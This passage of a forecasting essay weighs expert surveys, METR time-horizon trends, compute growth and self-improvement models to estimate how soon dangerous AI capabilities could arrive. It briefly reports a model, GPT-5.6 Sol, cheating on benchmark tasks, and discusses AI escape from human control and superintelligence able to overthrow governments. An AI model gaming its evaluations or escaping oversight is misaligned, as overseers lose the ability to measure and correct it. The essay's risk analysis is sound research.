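The cases so far show that even a leading expert's confident dismissal can fail within a few years. Expert confidence alone therefore can't support a 95% lower bound of a century. But the cases don't show how often such dismissals fail. People remember "moonshine" because it was wrong. Nobody collects the cases where a physicist called something a century away and it didn't appear, and there may be hundreds of them. The failed predictions of early AI are also a biased sample, because bold predictions are more memorable.

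Estimating a failure rate would require writing down forecasts in advance and then scoring all of them, including the dull ones. Forecasting tournaments do this over short periods. Brooks has done it alone. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many are labelled "no earlier than", which makes them lower bounds in the sense used here.

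Brooks's 2018 predictions have held up well. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared seven more predictions settled ahead of their dates, which left 19 open. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, operated in five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He had also set 2028 as the earliest date for a robot that could help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed, and no laboratory has reliably demonstrated any of these tasks.

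This is evidence that experts' lower bounds have some value, but it is limited, because most of the bounds tested so far were ten years or less and concerned products that companies have to build, sell and get past regulators. Brooks himself distinguishes the speed of new research ideas from the speed of large-scale deployment, and thinks many people confuse the two. A dangerous AI capability could do harm long before it became a mature, widely deployed product.

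Brooks also scores his own predictions. He still lists as open one of his predictions, that no driverless taxi service in a major American city will let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks objects that its cars depend on remote staff, who can tell them, for instance, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. His objection is reasonable, since people in 2018 expected cars to manage without such help, but a stricter judge might count the prediction as wrong.

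His record on language models is the most relevant to AI safety. In 2018 he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He was right on both counts, but he says he had no idea it would be large language models. He predicted when the technology would arrive without knowing what it would be able to do, and people preparing safeguards need to know its capabilities at least as much as its timing.

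Brooks's 2018 list gives no date for general AI. The closest item is a robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as well as a six-year-old understands humans, and Brooks does not expect one before 2050. In a survey of 18 people in a book by Martin Ford, the average answer for human-level AI was about 2099. Brooks answered 2200, but in 2019 he wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks.

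Nobody can score that forecast yet, but Brooks's argument for a late date can be examined now. A machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive a car at least as well as a person. If cars that can drive anywhere without help are 30 to 50 years away, then general AI must be at least that far away, and he thought it was much further. This is the right form for a lower bound, because it names something that has to come first and gives a reason to think it is distant. But even if every step is correct, the argument only supports a minimum of 30 to 50 years from 2019. The remaining centuries in the forecast depend on Brooks's judgement of how much harder the rest will be.

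The bound also applies only to AI that can do everything a person can. In 2014 Brooks thought that a malevolent AI would need a deep understanding of humans to succeed, as well as dexterous hands or other tools that could outmanipulate people. Robots still don't have such hands, and he may well be right that they won't for a long time. But people can misuse an AI system that has no intentions of its own, and a cyberattack doesn't require hands. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found its ten thousand serious software flaws even though it can't do physical tasks such as washing dishes or parking a car.

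## What surveys and forecasting panels say about early arrival

Brooks's forecast of centuries is one person's view, and it may reflect temperament as much as knowledge. Surveys and panels collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people. News reports usually quote the median forecast, but forecasts of early arrival matter more in deciding whether to wait.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

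In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, though it is now dated. In October 2023 they contacted people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, even if nobody adopted it.

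| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50% dates for the question about tasks and the question about occupations are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. The two questions ought to get similar answers, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation.

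Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Some may also have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

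A second experiment in the same survey is easier to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned half the respondents to name the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as ten and twenty years ahead. For the question about tasks, this change in the form of the answer doubled the time to a 50% chance, from 17 years in the first group to 34 in the second.

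People who want to put off preparation can therefore cite the survey's 2116 date, and people who want a moratorium can cite its 2047 date, but neither date is strong evidence.

The early dates for the two wordings are closer together than the medians. Both rows of the table happen to lie almost exactly on the constant-chance curve from the earlier discussion of medians. For tasks, with a median 24 years away, the curve reaches 5% in less than two years and 10% in under four. For occupations, with a median 93 years away, it reaches 5% in about seven years and 10% in about fourteen. So even the occupations wording, which put the median in the next century, implies a 5% chance of arrival by about 2030.

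These are averages over people who disagreed sharply. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and took the mean, and a mean of 10% can come from everyone giving 10% or from one person in ten giving 100% and the rest giving 0%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two wordings with equal weight and finds that the median expert gave automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%, so about a quarter were nearly sure that automation was more than 25 years away. If those researchers knew of an obstacle that ruled out earlier arrival, they had not convinced their colleagues.

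Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. In the six years before that, the date for tasks had moved by only one year. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but people from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The 10% date for tasks moved only from 2029 to 2027, so a planner who relied on it would have had far less to revise than one who relied on the 50% date.

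Respondents also estimated how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans within two years of machines being able to do every task. The median estimate was 10%, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Most researchers did not expect such a fast takeoff, but few had ruled it out.

### The 2026 panel

Newer figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with *superforecasters*, who have excellent records at predicting events in general. The institute surveyed them in April and May 2026.

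The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Then, assuming this would happen, they estimated when.

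The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Multiplying these figures by the 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and about a 40% chance by 2050. Without that step, they are easily misread as a 50% chance by 2050. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it puts the experts' 50% date in the late 2050s.

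The institute published no percentile below the 25th, so the 95% lower bound, the year when the cumulative chance of arrival reaches 5%, has to be guessed. It would be about 2029 if the yearly chance were constant until 2039, or about 2032 if the yearly chance started at zero and rose steadily. The panel's forecast is therefore compatible with a safe wait of three to six years, even though its median is three decades away. The forecast is also for a much broader milestone than expert-level cyberattack.

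In an earlier question to the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. They asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although nobody on the panel had given that probability.

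*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who predicts that 30% of colleagues will pick a scenario writes down 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction. The institute corrected the report in December 2025, and it now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists.

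The post also complained that the slow scenario was not slow. It included AI that could do half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and household robots that could load a dishwasher, and no option described less progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points may be right, but the lack of a slower option could still have pushed answers toward faster progress, and measuring that effect would require a second version of the question. The 2026 AGI question avoids the first problem because it asks for a probability directly, but it still depends on what a majority of panelists will agree to call AGI.

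### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and climate change. It later scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their error on AI.

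The largest known forecasting error is in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a median date of about 2054 for the same milestone, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. When Grace and colleagues had asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work.

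The institute's panel did only slightly better on this question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at about 30% or less. Panelists with high estimates often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low estimates mostly ignored such remarks or dismissed them as corporate talk.

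Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who took what the leaders predicted for the next six months, and expected it to take six to eighteen months instead, would have forecast well.

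His own forecast was too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. The score was 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that in the spring. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the total had passed that by July.

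This pattern is real, but the dozens of missed forecasts are not all independent evidence. Test scores and revenue rose together because the same models improved, so eighteen months of fast progress is perhaps closer to a single surprise. People who had applied Todd's rule to Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars would have done badly. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

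The direction of the forecasting errors still matters for a decision about waiting. A mathematical breakthrough that researchers expected to take three decades arrived nearly three decades early. The dates by which they gave broader abilities a 10% chance of arriving may also have been too late, and nothing in this record suggests moving them later.

### Where individual forecasters stand

Some people have published dates several times, so shifts in their forecasts can't come from a change in who was asked. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved their dates later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, also moved later. Todd was a rare exception, moving his date earlier. Then, between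 January and April 2026, everyone in this group who revised a date moved it earlier.

The forecasters define AGI differently, so the direction in which their dates moved is more informative than the dates themselves. The dates moved both earlier and later within about sixteen months, which suggests that any one person's date is uncertain by at least a few years. That uncertainty is a problem for someone planning to wait five years, but it does little to support waiting a hundred.

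The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved furthest. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% in July. Their predictions had therefore been too fast, unlike nearly everyone else's. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. He defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. After METR published its November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all put the likely date in 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, unless companies deliberately slow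 down.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about superintelligence in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said that it was at least most of a decade away. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The results in mathematics persuaded him. Ord had pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions in mathematics, as opposed to proving things. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies mainly want to know which methods work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist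 within a year.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in a conversation with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*) that there is not enough evidence that AI can speed up its own development many times over without more computing power and data. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he still gives a 10–20% chance that such a runaway improvement happens within three years. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Someone who accepted Erdil's estimate could not be 95% sure that a runaway improvement won't happen in the next three years.

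People who expect nothing for a century have little reason to keep revising a date, so those who publish AI timelines are not a random sample. Ng, who expects decades, and Brooks, who has named the year 2300, are closer to the late end of the range. The institute's panel is a better guide to the spread of informed opinion, but its members last answered before the summer and autumn results in mathematics.

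### The chance of a clear century

None of these groups directly estimated the chance of no arrival within a century, but their answers allow rough estimates. On the constant-chance curve, a 50% point 24 years away implies a chance of about 6%, and one 93 years away implies about 47%. The true average of many people's curves would probably have a longer tail than the 24-year curve. Much of that tail is extrapolated, because half the respondents in 2023 gave probabilities only for dates up to 40 or 50 years ahead.

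In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2075.

| Who | Milestone | Chance that it stays away for a century |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Under 10% |
| 2023 researchers, first wording | Every task | About 6%, perhaps more |
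| 2023 researchers, second wording | Every occupation | About 47% |
| 2023 researchers, pooled by AI Impacts | Tasks and occupations | Under 20% |
| 2026 panel, experts | AGI as the institute defined it | Under 20% |
| 2026 panel, superforecasters | AGI as the institute defined it | Under 20% |

The panel's figures are upper limits on the chance that AGI takes more than 100 years to arrive. The 20% covers everything after 2100, which is only 74 years away, so it includes some arrivals within the next 100 years. It also includes the possibility that AGI exists but most panelists refuse to call it that. Ord's own estimate for a wait of more than 100 years was about 10%.

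To justify postponing preparation for a hundred years, the last column would need a figure of around 95%. The highest figure there is 47%, and it is for the last occupation machines would master, which could happen long after the first dangerous capability appears.

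## What measured trends imply about the earliest date

Forecasters can also work out a date from measurements. To get a lower bound from a trend, they choose a measure of capability, a growth rate, a threshold at which the capability becomes dangerous, and an error range. If the measure now stands at H and doubles every d months, it reaches the threshold T after

d × log₂(T/H) months.

When growth is exponential, the wait depends on the logarithm of the danger threshold, so the threshold matters much less than the growth rate. A threshold a thousand times higher than expected adds only about ten doublings. If each doubling takes ten times as long as expected, the whole wait is ten times as long. A lower bound on the date comes from combining the fastest plausible growth with the lowest plausible threshold.

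### A worked example

METR's *time horizon* is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

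Time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and the human times come from people who are new to the project. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person does in two hours. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

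In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's test to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

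Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it becomes dangerous. Suppose the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, because an AI that could carry out a year-long software project alone could probably also run a long hacking campaign alone. That is 50 times a 40-hour week, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes 20 months, so the trend would reach the threshold in the summer of 2028.

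The table shows how the year changes under other assumptions. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. The 24-month column shows a hypothetical slowdown.

| Threshold, in human working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 6.5 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 2027 | 2027 | 2031 |
| A year | 2028 | 2029 | 2038 |
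| Ten years | 2029 | 2031 | 2044 |
| A hundred years | 2030 | 2033 | 2051 |

Raising the threshold from tasks that take a person a month to tasks that take a hundred years makes it 1,200 times higher, but delays the date by only about three years at the present growth rate. With a 6.5-month doubling time, a date of 2126 would require danger to begin about 184 doublings from now, at tasks that would take a person far longer than the age of the universe. No sensible threshold gives a wait of a century, so anyone who expects one has to argue that the trend will not continue.

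### How reliable the trend is

The horizons are very imprecise. In METR's older set of 228 tasks, only five take people 16 hours or longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The newer test has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

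Even large errors like these move the date relatively little. The two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24, which is 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months at the present rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the date by about four months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

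The doubling time has shortened, though. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that a separate index, which combines many benchmarks, began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The faster pace might not last if companies were only catching up on a neglected method. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet.

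Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount of heat. Nobody can say that a time horizon growing from one hour to two is the same improvement as one growing from one week to two. Fithian (2026), for example, found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. The trend may therefore have looked unusually fast while models were passing through that range. But they have long since passed it, and the horizon is still doubling at least as quickly.

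### Compute, algorithms and cost

The inputs to AI are another way to judge whether the trend can last. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, found that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. Most of that growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer, because the chips themselves improve much more slowly. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos (2023), in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found that computation per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years, a gain of roughly 40% a year.

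Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated this reduction at about sixfold a year. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute, that implies growth of about 27-fold a year in *effective compute*, the computation that would have been needed without the better algorithms.

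Algorithms may now account for more of the growth than that product suggests. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have dominated recent gains. Kaplan adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI probably used about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in early 2023. Had training compute grown fourfold every year since, it would have passed 10²⁷ in 2026. Anthropic therefore advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute the older trend implied.

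The cost of using AI is falling too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, a cyberattack that needed $1 million of computing today would need about $6,000 of it in two years. An estimate of when the first laboratory will reach a dangerous capability is therefore also a rough estimate of when many others will.

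### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project combines such trends in a timeline model. One of the model's main milestones is the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project at first dated this milestone by estimating when time horizons would become long enough, so its dates depended on much the same choices as the table above.

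*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes how those choices moved the forecasters' dates. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. These changes, along with new data, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

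By August the project preferred a different measure, how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current speed-up at 2x and assumed that the excess over 1x would double every five months. He thought an automated coder would mean a speed-up of about 20x. For the excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The current speed-up is hard to measure, but even if it were 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible figure, the automated coder would arrive only about two years later.

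The model's error range turned out to be too narrow. METR's November report implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of this below 4%, according to Lifland and colleagues. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task arrives before 2028. An error this large should reduce confidence in the model's late dates as well as its early ones. In August, Halstead had already lowered the model's chance of an automated coder by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

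### What biological anchors got wrong

The most discussed timeline model of 2020, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was based on computation rather than task lengths. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train *transformative AI*, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Her biological comparisons ranged from the computation one brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to the computation all animal brains did over evolution, about 10⁴¹.

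Her median was about 2050, and she left roughly a 20% chance for dates after 2100. Because the requirement was uncertain by 17 orders of magnitude, she also gave about a 10% chance of arrival by 2032. In *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines* (2022), she moved the median to about 2040 and the 10% date to about 2026.

The model assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years, which is a four- to eightfold gain over six years. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold gain each year, which compounds to about 47,000-fold over the same period. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the difference helps explain why the 2020 dates now look late. Anyone who had used those dates to decide when to start preparing would almost immediately have had to move the start forward by years.

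### Capabilities that have already arrived

The earliest date for some dangerous capabilities has already passed. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI for the first time treated a model as having reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Two months later, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed every step in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. But together with the thousands of serious flaws the model found in real software, it is strong evidence that expert-level offensive ability exists.

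The evidence in biology is more mixed. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains difficult questions about practical laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help novices make weapons. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent in July, and both companies described this as a precaution.

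AI models can now answer questions with expert-level knowledge, but whether they can turn a novice into a weapon-maker is still uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study by the research organisation Active Site, tested whether AI models helped 153 novices carry out laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models in that trial are now more than a year old.

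Another threshold, defined in Anthropic's safety policy, is met when AI research progresses twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra reads METR's November report as evidence that it already has. There is still a date to estimate for escape from human control, because METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

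### Limits on power, money and data

The resources used to train AI can't keep growing at their present rate for long. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year. Thirteen years of growth at that rate would raise the cost of a billion-dollar run to about the world's annual economic output. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Power plants and chip factories also take years to build.

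But these limits do not take effect soon enough to rule out early arrival. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues examined power, chips, data and communication delays, and judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Developers can also train on AI-generated text or on tasks that a computer can check, neither of which depends on the supply of human writing. Kaplan's figures suggest that a company may not need the largest possible run.

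If the number of chips stopped growing tomorrow, better chips would still add 40% a year to computing power. Algorithmic progress might also slow, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, which is why Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource. If algorithmic gains fell from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 2.1-fold a year instead of 27-fold, and what now takes one year would take about four and a half. A capability five years away at today's pace would then be about 22 years away. To be a century away under these conditions, a capability would have to be more than 22 years away at today's pace, and nothing about power or money shows that it is.

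If AI doesn't reach a given capability during the present boom, resource limits are a good reason to expect a long wait. They shift probability from the middle decades to the late ones, but barely change it for the next five years, when companies will still be scaling up.

### The gap between tests and real work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how well their models do on work their own staff give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these figures with extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolations for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer.

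Getting from Google's nine minutes to a full working year at 80% reliability would take 13.7 doublings. These would be complete in about 2031 if each took 3.6 months, in 2034 if each took 6.5 months and in 2054 if each took two years. A much worse starting point therefore delays the date by only a few years unless growth is also much slower. Naam argues that it is, because the gap widened between June and October. If that continues, the dates in the table are far too early. But a few months is a short record, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published comparable data.

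In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and it is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue. Even so, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to estimate a growth rate.

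The gap delays some dangers more than others. An employer needs reliably good work, and checking it can take as long as doing it. An attacker can try a hundred times, ignore the failures and know at once when a break-in has worked, so a 30% success rate that would be poor for an employee is excellent for an attacker. Weak judgment is therefore more likely to delay fully automated research than cyberattacks.

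### Missing ideas

Today's methods may lack something essential, such as a way to learn good judgment from scarce and slow feedback. Of these objections, only this one could in principle justify putting the earliest date many decades away, because no amount of money or computing power is sure to produce an idea. But as in the earlier example of five breakthroughs, the earliest date is that late only if several ideas are missing and researchers must find them one after another.

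Nobody has listed the new ideas that the remaining capabilities may require. Someone who considers limited resources, weak judgment and missing ideas serious obstacles can reasonably expect fully automated AI research to take decades. But to be 95% sure that it will take at least twenty years, they would need to be nearly certain that at least one of those obstacles will last that long, and the evidence for each is much too weak to justify that. The case for being 95% sure that it will take a century is even weaker.

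## How fast progress could run once AI does AI research

Once AI can automate AI research, how much time people then have depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. AI systems find better algorithms, training data or methods, and developers use them to train a system that is more capable or cheaper to run. The developers then use the new system for research, giving it harder problems or running more copies of it. If it finds the next improvements sooner than its predecessor would have, progress speeds up.

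*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that even fully automated research could slow down if new ideas became harder to find, or if the work had to wait for something AI could not supply. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

### The comparison with a nuclear pile

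In 2008 Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to Fermi's first reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction in such a pile grows only if each nucleus that splits causes, on average, more than one further split. Fermi's team added layer after layer with little visible effect until the average passed one. At about 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky argued that AI could likewise contribute more and more to its own improvement for years with modest results, then cross a threshold beyond which progress keeps accelerating.

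The comparison assumes that the average stays above one. In the pile it did, because the next uranium nucleus is as easy to split as the last. In AI research the average may fall, because researchers can make each discovery only once and tend to make the easy ones first. Fermi could calculate beforehand roughly when the pile would go critical, and he had control rods to stop it. He had time to use them because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late. Slow experiments and long training runs might give people a similar delay with AI, but nobody can yet calculate where the threshold lies.

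### A model of the feedback

Economists replace the pile's constant average with a number that allows for harder ideas. Let S be the level of software, measured for example by how much research a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips. In the standard model, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S to the power k:

(1/S) × dS/dt = c × S^k

The constant c sets the starting pace. Better software does more research, which raises k, and ideas that are harder to find lower it. Each doubling of S takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, a small difference in k matters a great deal after a few years:

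| k | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 121 months |

With k = 0.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that all of them, including the first, add up to a finite total of 6/(1 − 2^(−0.2)) months, or about 46. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely good in under four years. With k = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so growth slows but never stops.

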